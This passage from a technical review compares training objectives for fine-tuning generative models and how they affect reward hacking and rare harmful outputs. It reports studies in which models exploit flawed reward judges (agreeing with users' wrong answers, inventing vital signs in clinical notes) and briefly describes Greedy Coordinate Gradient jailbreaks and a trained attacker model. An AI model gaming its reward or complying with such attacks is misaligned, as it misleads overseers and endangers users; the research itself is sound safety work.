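Zhao and colleagues compared the share of bad responses with the average return (the reward minus the KL penalty). RePULSe improved the trade-off between them in both settings, though in the smaller one only where bad responses were already rare. It did so with half as many updates to the main model, because each of its steps needs two sets of samples and every method had the same sampling budget. With equal numbers of updates, its advantage grew.

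To isolate the effect of RePULSe's second model, one comparison had the main model supply its own samples for the second step. This version still lowered the probability of the bad responses it sampled, but it rarely sampled any, and RePULSe achieved a better trade-off. RePULSe also did better than reinforcement learning with a transformed reward. That reward penalized the worst responses much more heavily, but even a severe penalty has little effect on a response that training does not sample.

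They also attacked the trained models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a meaningless string that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. For each of 10 requests, they ran the search for 250 steps and drew 1,000 responses. The attack counted as a success if even one response scored below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, most clearly in the larger setting when α was high. Ten requests are too few for a precise estimate, but the test is strict, because a model that gives a bad response once in 1,000 tries would fail it 63% of the time.

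These larger experiments are weaker evidence about slow training than the two-token one, because their target contains bad responses. At β = 2, a response that scores 10 points below the others is only about 150 times rarer relative to them than it is under the reference model. At β = 0.2, a gap of just 5 points makes a response about 70 billion times rarer. Some of the improvement in the larger experiments may therefore come from RePULSe moving the model away from the target. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, with a KL penalty, reducing bad responses below their share in the ideal solution must lower average return somewhat.

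The method also depends on training being nearly finished. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer to converge, RePULSe fell far behind ordinary methods that had made twice as many updates. RePULSe also used the same reward model to guide training and to identify bad responses, so both steps would have missed harmful responses that the reward model scored highly.

### A mass-covering objective that helps remove harm

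Zhao and colleagues train the second model, q, by minimizing the forward KL divergence, KL(σ || q). They choose this mass-covering direction so that q produces as many kinds of bad output as possible. If q produced only one kind, the main model would learn to avoid that kind and keep producing the others.

In the two-token experiment, plain reward maximization, which is not mass-covering, left a harmful tail that a mass-covering objective then helped to remove. This complicates the usual worry that mass-covering objectives preserve harmful responses. Rare harmful responses from a trained model are not evidence that its developers used a mass-covering objective, because any of the three gradients above could have left them there.

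Even the forward KL fit did not reliably cover its target. One way to train q is with distributional policy gradients, the method that f-DPG generalizes. If all of q's samples for a prompt are the same response, their weights still add up to one, so the update makes that response more likely, including in the next batch. Zhao and colleagues found that this feedback could concentrate q on particular responses. They used a different estimator of the same forward KL gradient, which makes no update when all the samples are identical, and it gave a better trade-off in their larger experiments. So training with a mass-covering objective can still concentrate the model on a few responses if the samples do not cover the target.

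A deliberately unsafe model can also help estimate how likely rare harmful responses are. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses one made by altering the original model's internal activations, and reports that drawing responses from it and reweighting them can estimate harmful-output probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Drawing 500 samples from the original model would usually produce no harmful output.

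### What a fixed dataset leaves out

Methods such as DPO usually train offline, on a fixed set of responses, so they can't directly penalize a harmful response that is missing from that set. A response that occurs once in a million samples has about a 5% chance of appearing in a dataset of 50,000.

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so its gradient on every other logit in the softmax is zero. The probabilities of responses outside the pair change only because all probabilities must add up to one, and they can rise. If the preferred response has a probability of 1% and the rejected one 10%, raising the preferred response's logit by 1 and lowering the rejected one's by 1 makes every other response about 5% more likely, including any harmful ones.

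Tajwar and colleagues observed a related shift in real models. When they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the AlpacaFarm preference data, DPO made both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely. The lost probability went to responses outside the data, which could be better or worse than those in it. With a 7-billion-parameter model and the UltraFeedback data, the preferred responses became more likely. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that this was because the two responses in each UltraFeedback pair differed more.

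Their study was an early attempt to explain why reinforcement learning often did better than training on fixed data. It examined the effects of on-policy sampling and of a "negative gradient" that explicitly lowers the probability of bad responses. In one task, the true reward was higher for shorter responses, which the reference model rarely gave. PPO did better when it drew fresh samples more often, and DPO did better than supervised training on the preferred responses alone. In another task, the best responses had the average length of those in the data, and neither feature made much difference. DPO on fresh samples did best when good responses were rare.

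The clearest test of the negative gradient used a simple artificial problem with a known reward. Training on only the best of several responses did worse than IPO, a method similar to DPO. Adding a term that lowered the probability of the rejected responses closed most of the gap.

Tajwar and colleagues describe both features as mode-seeking, including the negative gradient in DPO, while Ji and colleagues proved that a generalized form of DPO is a forward KL fit. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Tajwar and colleagues use "mode-seeking" to describe how a method moves probability during training, not which divergence it minimizes. Still, it is another reason not to predict a method's safety from whether it is called mode-seeking or mass-covering.

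Their results also concern making rare good responses common, which on-policy training does more easily than making bad responses rare. The training signal for a response depends on how often the model samples it, so the signal grows as a good response becomes more likely and fades as a bad one becomes less likely.

### Noise changes the model too

Slow training leaves unwanted responses in place. Sampling noise can also remove responses the developer wanted to keep, as Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*.

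One study examines a model that repeatedly samples its own responses and trains on them as if they were all correct. This training gives no information about which responses are better, and the average update is zero. But random variation between batches can still make the model's responses less varied. Suppose the model gives two answers equally often, and a random batch shifts the split to 60% and 40%, with either answer equally likely to gain. Each answer's average probability is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. The next batch then starts from this less varied model. Over many updates, this variance accumulation can concentrate the model on a few responses that the reward never favored.

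Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls at each step if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update. For a softmax over two responses, this condition holds only while the more likely one has a probability below about 82%. Above that, a small random update raises the expected entropy slightly. The theorem therefore does not show that noise alone must drive every model to a single answer.

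Their experiments still suggest that the effect is real. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on its own answers to school mathematics problems, its entropy fluctuated but fell in the long run. They then reversed the reward, so that every sampled response counted as bad. This usually raises entropy, because the model mostly samples its most common responses and training makes those less likely. The theory still predicts that entropy will fall on average, so the rare decreases must be large. They observed such decreases.

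Averaged over many runs, this kind of noise leaves each response's probability roughly unchanged, so it is not a way to remove harm. A rare harmful response disappears from most runs but becomes more common in a few. By contrast, when the target moves with the model, the tilting accumulates and always favors the responses with the highest proxy reward.

The noise in sampled updates depends on the direction of the KL divergence. When a model matches its target, log(π/π*) is zero for every response, so every reverse KL update is zero. Forward KL training on samples from the target still makes random updates that cancel only on average. When the model is far from its target, the logarithm can become very large and make the reverse KL updates noisier.

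Huang and colleagues tested this by training student models to imitate teacher models. Students trained with forward KL learned from their teachers' responses, while those trained with reverse KL learned from responses they generated themselves. The table gives average scores on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Student and teacher | Student before training | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
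| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, teacher trained 50 steps further | 8.1 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, teacher trained 200 steps further | 8.1 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, much stronger teacher | 15.3 | 47.5 | 3.2 |

Reverse KL was slightly better with the nearby teachers and failed badly with the distant one. Each result comes from a single run, and the source of the samples changed along with the direction of the KL. Still, the last row shows that a method can end far from its target when the target is fixed and only the training differs.

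### Preserving variety among correct answers

Ordinary KL penalties limit this drift, but they also limit how much the model can improve. Huang and colleagues propose a narrower penalty for rewards of 1 and 0. Let π⁺ be the model's distribution over responses that earn a reward of 1, rescaled to sum to one, and define π_ref⁺ in the same way. Their conditional KL penalty is

KL(π⁺ || π_ref⁺)

The new penalty applies to changes in the proportions of different correct answers, but not to an increase in their total probability. Its estimate takes log(π/π_ref) for each correct response in a batch and subtracts the average over the correct responses to that prompt. Suppose two correct answers to a prompt have log-ratios of 2 and 1. The ordinary penalty discourages both. After subtracting the average of 1.5, the new penalty discourages the first answer and encourages the second by the same amount.

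Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO on competition mathematics problems. A strong ordinary KL penalty severely limited the gain in accuracy, while the conditional penalty allowed higher accuracy and preserved variety among the correct answers. In a longer run of 20 passes through the data, a conditional penalty of strength 1 preserved about as much variety as an ordinary one of strength 0.3, again with higher accuracy. Models trained without any penalty did well on problems similar to the training set but solved far fewer of the much harder Apex 2025 problems when given many attempts. The conditional penalty did better on those problems than an ordinary penalty of similar strength.

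This penalty uses the mode-seeking direction, but it is meant to preserve variety. At any penalty strength, its ideal solution is the filtered target, which receives the full reward and no penalty. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 30% of the time and, 0.1% of the time, gives an exploit that passes the check. The filtered target then gives the exploit about 0.33% of the time.

This is an attractive target for limiting both reward hacking and harm, provided harmful responses fail the check. However, Huang and colleagues tested it only on mathematics, and the penalty does not speed up the removal of responses that fail.

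## What experiments show about hacking and safety

The largest experiment supporting a mass-covering objective is in video generation. Ye and colleagues developed Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning (DDRL), which combines reward maximization with continued training on example videos. They tested it with about a million GPU hours and roughly 9,600 human judgments.

### Anchoring a video model to data

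Diffusion models generate an image or video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In standard training, the model learns to predict the noise that was added to real examples. Apart from how it weights the steps, this is the same as minimizing KL(p_data || π), the forward KL divergence from the examples to the model. DDRL keeps this loss during reinforcement learning. The loss therefore anchors the model to a set of examples and does not require it to cover the tilted target.

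Ye and colleagues trained two versions of the video model Cosmos2.5, with 2 and 14 billion parameters. One proxy reward, VideoAlign, averaged scores for visual quality, motion and match to the prompt, and the other, VBench, averaged five automatic measures. They measured true reward by the votes of 15 people, about half of them co-authors, who did not know which method had made each video. They compared DDRL with the original model, with DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty, and with FlowGRPO, which has the usual reverse KL penalty. DDRL won all 24 comparisons, by margins of 3.1 to 22.9 percentage points.

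These margins alone do not show that FlowGRPO hacked the reward. With the smaller model, FlowGRPO's proxy reward never exceeded the original model's, so it had gained nothing by exploiting errors. Longer runs are better evidence of hacking. After 256 training iterations instead of 128, both rivals had higher rewards than the original model, yet people preferred the original model's videos. DDRL's reward also rose with longer training, but additional votes showed no loss of quality.

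Ye and colleagues think the rival methods failed because the usual penalty relies on the current model's own outputs. As training moves these outputs away from the data, the reference model has to assign probabilities to half-finished videos unlike any it has seen, and those probabilities may be unreliable. When they raised β to 0.1, the measured divergence leveled off, but noisy textures still appeared in the videos. Cohen and colleagues described a similar weakness in language models.

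This explains why the reverse KL penalty could fail, but not why the forward one would succeed. DDRL's practical algorithm has roughly the same optimum as reward maximization with a forward KL penalty, and in the four-response example that optimum gave the exploit a 57% probability at β = 1. If DDRL resists hacking, the training process is probably the reason. The runs were short, and the weights that generate videos must also keep predicting the noise in real ones, which leaves the network less freedom to learn strange textures. Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues treat a rise of more than 10% in the loss on real examples as a warning sign, because the outputs were mostly hacked when that happened.

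A second experiment largely rules out the possibility that the examples helped simply by being good videos. The researchers trained the image generator SD3.5-Medium to render requested text correctly, and anchored it to the original model's own images. DDRL reached a text accuracy of 0.823, close to FlowGRPO's 0.845, and people preferred its images by 22.1 points. Models trained with the rival methods had learned to draw large, centered captions on simplified pictures.

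### Penalizing only suspicious samples

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, used the same image generator and text-rendering task. They kept the reverse KL penalty but applied it to only about 10% of the samples, choosing images that ranked much higher under the proxy reward than under two other reward models. GARDO also resets the reference model to the current model from time to time, and gives more weight to good images that differ from the others in their group.

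The table compares the two studies. ImageReward is a learned model of human preferences that neither study used as its training reward.

| Study | Training | Text accuracy (proxy) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | None | 0.566 | 1.13 |
| | No KL penalty | 0.846 | 0.80 |
| | Reverse KL penalty | 0.845 | 1.03 |
| | DDRL | 0.823 | 1.14 |
| He and colleagues | None | 0.58 | 0.83 |
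| | No KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| | Reverse KL penalty | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| | GARDO | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In both studies, training without a penalty raised the proxy and lowered ImageReward. With a reverse KL penalty, the two studies ended with almost the same text accuracy, but ImageReward fell in one and rose in the other. Something other than the direction of the penalty must explain this difference.

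One candidate is GRPO's usual step of dividing each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If all the images in a group score nearly the same, this step turns tiny, meaningless differences into strong training signals. He et al. left it out of their reverse KL run. In runs without any penalty, this change alone raised ImageReward from 0.61 to 0.68 and barely lowered text accuracy.

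GARDO uses ImageReward to choose which samples to penalize, so the ImageReward column is biased in its favor. HPSv3 is another preference model, and it was not used in training. On the text task, GARDO scored 9.75 on HPSv3, the ordinary reverse KL penalty 9.89 and the original model 9.70. On a second task, which rewarded images for showing the right objects in the right numbers and places, GARDO scored 9.27, the ordinary penalty 10.17 and the original model 9.70. The ordinary penalty protected quality better on this second task, but its proxy reward reached only 0.81, compared with 0.95 for GARDO. A mode-seeking penalty can therefore prevent hacking in this setting, but it slows progress.

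The gate also changes the target. If it flags only the exploit in the four-response example and the reference model stays fixed, the unflagged responses carry no penalty, so only the one with the highest reward keeps any probability. At β = 1, the optimum assigns about 0.0003% probability to the exploit, none to the harmful answer, and the rest to the good answer. Both the exploit and the harmful answer are therefore less likely than under the tilted target.

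Repeatedly resetting the reference model gradually undoes the benefit. If every round reached its optimum, each would multiply the exploit's probability by about 2.7, and the exploit would completely displace the good answer in the fourteenth round. GARDO's longer run on the text task is consistent with a mild form of this drift. Between steps 600 and 1,400, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and ImageReward fell from 0.92 to 0.87.

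### Correcting the reward and keeping the tilt

A developer can also keep the exponential tilt and correct the reward. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study which responses experts should label when the developer can afford labels for only a few.

Developers often label responses from the reference model, which would almost never include a one-in-a-million exploit. The paper's main bound shows what this costs. Let r be the corrected reward. The shortfall in the true objective (true reward minus the KL penalty) is at most

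C × Var(true reward − r) / (2β)

The variance is computed over the distribution from which the developer drew the labeled responses. C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under any of the tilted targets in question to its probability under that distribution. In the four-response example, the target at β = 0.15 gives the exploit a probability of about one half, so C is about 500,000 if the labeled responses came from the reference model.

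The paper's alternative, envelope sampling, finds the labeling distribution that minimizes the worst-case C, assuming the true reward is not too far from the proxy. In practice, the developer first optimizes a model against the flawed proxy, draws responses from it, and keeps the rarer ones more often. The experts then see the exploits that optimization would produce.

One experiment involves no training. A Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a belief in a wrong answer. Only two answers were possible, the right one and the user's, so Dandapanthula and colleagues could compute the tilted target exactly. The proxy was a judge that rewarded agreement with the user.

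| Distribution | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 3.1% |
| Target for the flawed judge, β = 0.25 | 37.7% |
| Target after 256 labels on the original model's answers | above 33% |
| Target after 256 labels on envelope samples | 2.1% |

All the hacking here comes from the target, so a perfect fit in either direction would also give wrong answers 37.7% of the time. Collecting a label for every possible answer took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model, or about 31 times as many. This is close to the ratio the theory predicts when bad answers make up 3% of the samples.

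The second experiment trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the true reward in place of physicians. After these simulated physicians had labeled eight notes, another model rewrote the judge's instructions, and DPO trained the note writer against the new judge.

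With labels on the original model's notes, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, and quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. With envelope samples, the share fell to 1.0% and quality rose slightly, to 0.658. The completeness score rose in both cases, so it did not reveal the problem. Eight labels were enough because the judge's errors followed one pattern that a rewritten instruction could address, whereas a judge with many unrelated errors would need more.

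### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but models trained with it can still over-optimize. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured this with a gold reward model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to summarize Reddit posts, had the gold model label which summary in each pair was better, and trained on those labels for two passes through the data. The gold model then compared the trained model's summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset.

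The labels thus came from the true reward, and any over-optimization came from learning too much from a limited set of pairs. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of its variants reached their best win rate after training on 30–40% of the data. The win rate then fell while the KL divergence from the reference model kept growing.

Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to the source of the responses. Near the start of training, DPO's loss contains a term that acts like a reverse KL penalty. The resemblance holds only while the responses in the data look like samples from the current model. As the model moves away, the penalty weakens. Their remedy multiplies the update for each pair by

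w = (π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) × (π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. This technique, importance sampling, makes old samples count as if they came from the current model. They cap w, since a few huge weights could otherwise dominate training.

At β = 0.01, the weighted method had the highest average win rate, and its win rate did not collapse later in training. Its KL divergence from the reference model stopped growing at about 30 nats. This is largely because of the weights. If both responses in a pair fall to a tenth of their original probability, the pair's weight falls to 0.01 and the pair has little further effect on the model. Nguyen and colleagues compare this effect to early stopping.

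This experiment is unusually informative because the weights don't change the ideal target. With unlimited pairs and labels that follow the usual model of preferences, the tilted target fits every pair, so weighting the updates by positive numbers cannot move the minimum. The gain came from the training process, and from making DPO behave more like on-policy training with a reverse KL penalty, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for mass-covering.

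In a dialogue test, the weighted method beat the dataset's preferred responses 84.6% of the time according to a reward model and 74.0% according to GPT-4. Ordinary DPO's rates were 81.8% and 71.1%. The weights improved both figures but left the gap between the judges at almost 11 points. The gap was about 26 points for a variant of DPO that penalizes long responses, even though the variant was designed to remove a common form of hacking.

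### Distribution matching by trajectory balance

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as an alternative to reward maximization. The method comes from research on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. The argument for such methods is that a reward maximizer over-optimizes the dominant peak of the reward and neglects less common but valid solutions. If that peak is an error in the reward, a model that has collapsed onto it produces only the wrongly rewarded responses.

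FlowRL's loss, called trajectory balance, takes the logarithm of the target's formula and squares the amount by which the model violates it:

L(y) = (log Z + log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β)²

The loss is zero for every response only when π = π*. With the correct Z, the expression in brackets is log(π(y)/π*(y)). For responses drawn from the current model, the average gradient is therefore

E_π[2 log(π(y)/π*(y)) ∇ log π(y)] = 2 ∇KL(π || π*)

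FlowRL fits its target, π*, by minimizing reverse KL. Zhu and colleagues explain that they use reverse KL because they can sample from the model but not from the target. "Distribution matching" describes the goal of reaching π*, and standard RLHF with a KL penalty has the same goal. If the samples come from another source, trajectory balance still has its minimum at π*, but its gradient is no longer that of reverse KL.

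In practice, FlowRL also divides the log-probabilities by the response's length, because long chains of reasoning otherwise make the gradients explode. It multiplies the normalized reward by 15. For responses of equal length L, the loss is then zero at a tilted target with β = 1/(15L). For 1,000 tokens, β is about 0.00007, which gives a far stronger tilt than the common setting of 0.001.

The ideal solution can also favor a longer answer over a shorter one that earns the same reward, which is a problem if padding is a concern. Suppose two correct answers earn the same reward and each has a 15% probability under the reference model, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 2,000. With the rewards held fixed, the loss is zero when the short answer has a probability of about 32% and the long one about 68%.

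FlowRL still outperformed PPO and GRPO. With Qwen2.5-32B, it averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 35.6% for FlowRL, 32.0% for PPO and 32.5% for GRPO. FlowRL also did best on three coding benchmarks. When GPT-4o-mini rated how much the solutions to competition problems differed, FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO.

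The cause of these gains is unclear because FlowRL and the methods it was compared with did not use the same β, and other parts of the training method had large effects. For example, FlowRL reuses responses from slightly older versions of the model and corrects for this with importance weights. Without the correction, the smaller model's average fell to 26.7%, below GRPO's.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *GFlowRL* that FlowRL also doesn't need the small network it trains to estimate log Z for each prompt. Average accuracy was 36.2% when they replaced the network's output with random numbers, compared with 35.6% for the trained network. The replacement did no harm because an error in log Z adds the same constant to the bracket for every response to a prompt. Over samples from the current model, the constant's effect on the gradient averages to exactly zero without the division by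 length, and to about zero with it. The error does add a lot of noise, and in one FlowRL run gradients exploded in 55 of 421 steps.

GFlowRL instead estimates log Z from the responses already in the batch and limits the effect of outliers. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with it reached a rating of 2048 on the programming site Codeforces, 144 points above FlowRL. Training also stayed stable for models with up to 235 billion parameters. Both methods fit the same kind of target in the same kind of way, so this improvement again comes from the training process.

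Neither FlowRL's reported results nor Liu and colleagues' headline results include a test for reward hacking. In mathematics and code, the reward comes from checking answers or running tests, and the benchmarks score models in much the same way. Higher accuracy on new problems shows that the models learned something useful, but detecting an answer that passes by exploiting a flaw in the check would require a second, better check. More varied solutions are not evidence against hacking either, since a model can find many ways to exploit the same flaw.

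### Evidence on harmful responses

Experiments on harmful responses address the question less directly. *SafeSteer* uses reverse KL to concentrate on one explicit refusal, which is reasonable because a model that declines dangerous requests in one way is no less safe than one that declines them in many ways. But this does not show that a model fit to the same refusals with forward KL would give harmful answers more often.

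The study of on-policy self-distillation described earlier did vary the direction of the KL divergence, and forward KL alone left fewer harmful answers. But the target was a safer teacher model, so there was little harmful behavior to preserve. The worry about mass-covering applies to targets built from a reference model that still gives harmful responses, and this comparison provides little evidence about that case.

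Liu and colleagues list "LLM safety" among their test areas, but in that test they used GFlowRL to train an attacker, a model that writes prompts to make other models comply with harmful requests. Its first attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time on the AdvBench benchmark and 79.5% on HarmBench. A varied attacker, like RePULSe's second model, can help developers find many kinds of failure. However, the result does not show how much harmful behavior remains in a model that developers have trained to be safe.

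The result on clinical notes may be the most relevant to safety, because an invented blood pressure reading both exploits the reward and endangers the patient. Removing such readings took a better reward, and both conditions used DPO as the final training method.

### Which comparisons held the target fixed

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that a regularizer determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes. A study that swaps one penalty for another therefore changes both. The table sorts the main comparisons by whether they avoided changing both at once.

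| Comparison | Ideal target | What else differed | Separate measure of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four divergences with f-DPG (Go and colleagues) | Same | Noise in the training signal | None for sentiment |
| Generalized DPO and EXO (Ji and colleagues) | Same | Little | GPT-4 |
| DPO with and without importance weights (Nguyen and colleagues) | Same at each β | How long each pair affects training | Gold reward model |
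| FlowRL and GFlowRL (Liu and colleagues) | Same form | Estimate of Z, limits on outliers | None in the headline results |
| Trivia answers before and after relabeling (Dandapanthula and colleagues) | Changed on purpose | Nothing | Known answers |
| Clinical notes with two sets of labels (Dandapanthula and colleagues) | Changed on purpose | Fitting errors | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| DDRL and FlowGRPO (Ye and colleagues) | Different | Source of samples, training settings | Human votes |
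| GARDO and GRPO (He and colleagues) | Different | Moving reference, reward for variety | Preference models |
| FlowRL and GRPO (Zhu and colleagues) | Not matched | β, division by length, importance weights | None |

Only the studies in the first two rows of the table isolate the direction of the divergence. Neither measured harmful responses, and only the second used an independent judge, whose verdicts on hacking did not consistently favor either direction. DDRL has the most human evidence of any study listed, but it changed the target, the samples and the divergence together, so its results cannot be attributed to the divergence alone. The trivia experiment shows most clearly that a target can cause hacking by itself. Training can also cause over-optimization when the target stays the same, which the importance-weighting experiment shows most clearly.

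## How to measure the two effects separately

An experiment that could settle the question would hold the target fixed, vary only the divergence, and count both exploits and harmful responses. Nobody appears to have reported one, so the design below is a proposal. It splits the trained model's probability for any set of responses S into two parts:

π(S) = π*(S) + (π(S) − π*(S))

π*(S) is the target's share, which a perfect fit would reproduce under any of the divergences. The part in brackets is the excess, which comes from the fit and the training process. It is negative if the model gives these responses less often than the target does.

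In the four-response example at β = 0.25, suppose a trained model gives the exploit 0.30% of the time and the harmful answer 0.02% of the time.

| | Exploit | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.30% | 0.0200% |
| Target's share | 0.49% | 0.0005% |
| Excess | −0.19 points | +0.0195 points |

All of this model's hacking comes from the target, and a closer fit would make it worse. About 97% of its harmful answers come from its imperfect fit to that target, and a perfect fit would reduce them from one in 5,000 to about one in 180,000. The trained model's rates alone don't reveal these causes, which need different fixes. The developer should correct the reward or raise β to reduce the hacking, but improve the training to reduce the harmful answers.

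### Estimating the target's share

A developer can estimate π*(S) without training anything. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that tilting changes the average of any score by that score's covariance with exp(r/β)/Z under the reference model. If the score is 1 for responses in S and 0 for all others, its average is the probability of S, so

π*(S) − π_ref(S) = Cov_ref(1_S, exp(r/β)/Z)

This works for the harmful answer, which appears about 100 times in 10,000 samples from the reference model, but not for the one-in-a-million exploit, which would almost certainly not appear in them.

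Samples from the trained model are more useful here if each response is weighted by π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/π(y). The model in the table would produce about 30 exploits in 10,000 samples. Each exploit gets about 1.6 times the weight of a good answer, which turns the model's rate of 0.30% into the target's 0.49%, with a standard error just under a fifth of the latter. Pooling samples from all the trained models is safest, since one model may have missed an exploit that another found.

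In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample from tilted distributions more directly. Their method repeatedly cuts a text at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps or rejects the new version so that texts eventually appear in the proportions set by the tilted distribution. They combine samples from several tilt strengths, which also gives an estimate of Z for each strength. They tested the method on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, looking for unusually hard-to-read stories.

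### The proposed comparison

All runs would share a reference model, a proxy reward model, a set of prompts and a value of β. The reference model should still give some harmful responses, because otherwise a mass-covering fit would have none to preserve. As in the gold-reward experiments, a stronger reward model would stand in for true reward, and exploits would be responses that the proxy scores much higher than the stronger model does. A separate safety judge would identify harmful responses. It helps to count harmful responses with low proxy rewards separately from those that score as high as good answers, because a perfect fit would keep many of the high-scoring ones.

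The runs would differ in whether they minimize forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence. Go and colleagues made a fixed-target comparison with f-DPG, which can minimize all three using the model's own samples. Jensen–Shannon is a useful check because it is a compromise between the other two. If coverage explains the differences, its results should usually fall between theirs. If it beats both, as it did in their word tasks, noise in the training signal is a more likely explanation than coverage.

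Separating the two effects requires testing several values of β. In the four-response example, a reverse KL fit that keeps only the heavier peak switches from no hacking to constant hacking at about β = 0.15, while a forward KL fit would change gradually. Results from a single value near 0.15 could therefore suggest either that mass-covering causes hacking or that it limits hacking, depending on which side of the switch that value falls.

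Each setting also needs several runs with different random seeds. If two peaks are equally heavy and each run ends on one of them at random, five runs have a 6% chance of all ending on the same peak. Testing three divergences at three values of β with five seeds each takes 45 runs, which is practical for a small model.

The developer would then compare the models in three ways:

- **At equal numbers of training samples**, which shows what each objective achieves for the same sampling cost.
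- **At equal distance from the reference model**, measured by KL(π || π_ref), so that a method doesn't look safer just because it has changed the model less.
- **At equal proxy reward**, where a lower gold reward indicates more hacking.

None of these is sufficient alone. At β = 0.25, for example, the target is 0.49 nats from the reference model, but removing every harmful answer requires a shift of only 0.01 nats. Two models at the same distance can therefore have very different probabilities of harmful answers.

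The table shows what different results would mean if they hold across seeds, values of β and all three comparisons. "Lower" and "higher" describe forward KL relative to reverse KL.

| Result | Does mass-covering resist hacking? | Does mass-covering preserve harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower exploit excess, similar harmful excess | Yes | No |
| Similar exploit excess, higher harmful excess | No | Yes |
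| Lower exploit excess, higher harmful excess | Yes | Yes |
| Every excess near zero | No, the target explains the hacking | No, the target explains the harm |
| Similar excesses that shrink with more training | No, training was unfinished | No, training was unfinished |
| Higher exploit excess, lower harmful excess | No, the opposite | No, the opposite |

A lower exploit excess should also come with a higher gold reward at equal proxy reward. If it doesn't, the model may have replaced the exploits in S with others outside S.

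### Counting rare responses

The harmful excess may be a few responses in a million, so the test depends on measuring very small probabilities.

Exact calculation is possible for very short outputs, and Zhao and colleagues did it for two-token outputs. There are about 2.5 billion of these, but a language model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens at once. One pass covers the first token, and about 50,000 more cover every possible second token. With ten tokens there are about 10^47 sequences, which is far too many for exact calculation.

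Plain sampling works for responses of any length but needs many samples. If a response has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate when n samples contain no such response. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million samples. Comparing two models takes more. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of two in a million from one in a million at the usual 5% significance level, we would need about 24 million samples from each.

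Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. It draws responses from a second model, the sampler, that produces the rare responses more often. It then weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the sampler. Suppose harmful responses have a total probability of one in a million under the original model, and the sampler produces them half the time, keeping their relative frequencies the same. Each harmful sample then has a weight of 0.000002. About 50 of 100 samples will be harmful, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.000002/100, or one in a million, with a relative standard error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million samples for the same precision.

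Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed a simpler version of this problem, where the rare output was a single token and only the input varied. More recent methods handle whole responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tests its steered, unsafe sampler on five chat models and 313 harmful requests. Its estimates match those from 10,000 plain samples but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method chooses the sampler's settings by minimizing a forward KL divergence from the original model's harmful responses, so here too a mass-covering objective helps find harmful responses.

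Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, measure much rarer events. They make the sampler by adjusting the original model's weights until the event becomes common, and limit the adjustment when a few samples start to dominate the estimate. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, with GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For events in which particular tokens appear, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation needed to train the sampler.

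Even so, the estimates are rough. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value in 95% of repeated runs. That is accurate enough to detect the harmful excess in the first table, where the model's rate is 36 times the target's, but not to reliably distinguish two divergences whose harmful rates differ by a factor of two.

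The main danger is a sampler that misses some kinds of harmful response. Suppose the one-in-a-million total consists of two equally likely kinds, and the sampler produces one kind half the time but the other only once in 10,000 samples. With 100 samples, the estimate will usually be about half the true value, and the error can't be detected from the samples. About one such estimate in 100 will include the missing kind and be roughly 50 times too high, which makes the average over many estimates correct even though any single one is misleading.

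This could bias the proposed test. If forward KL leaves many kinds of harmful response and reverse KL leaves only a few, a sampler will probably miss more of the harmful responses in the forward KL models, making them look safer than they are. One precaution is to train a separate sampler for each model and evaluate every model on the combined samples.

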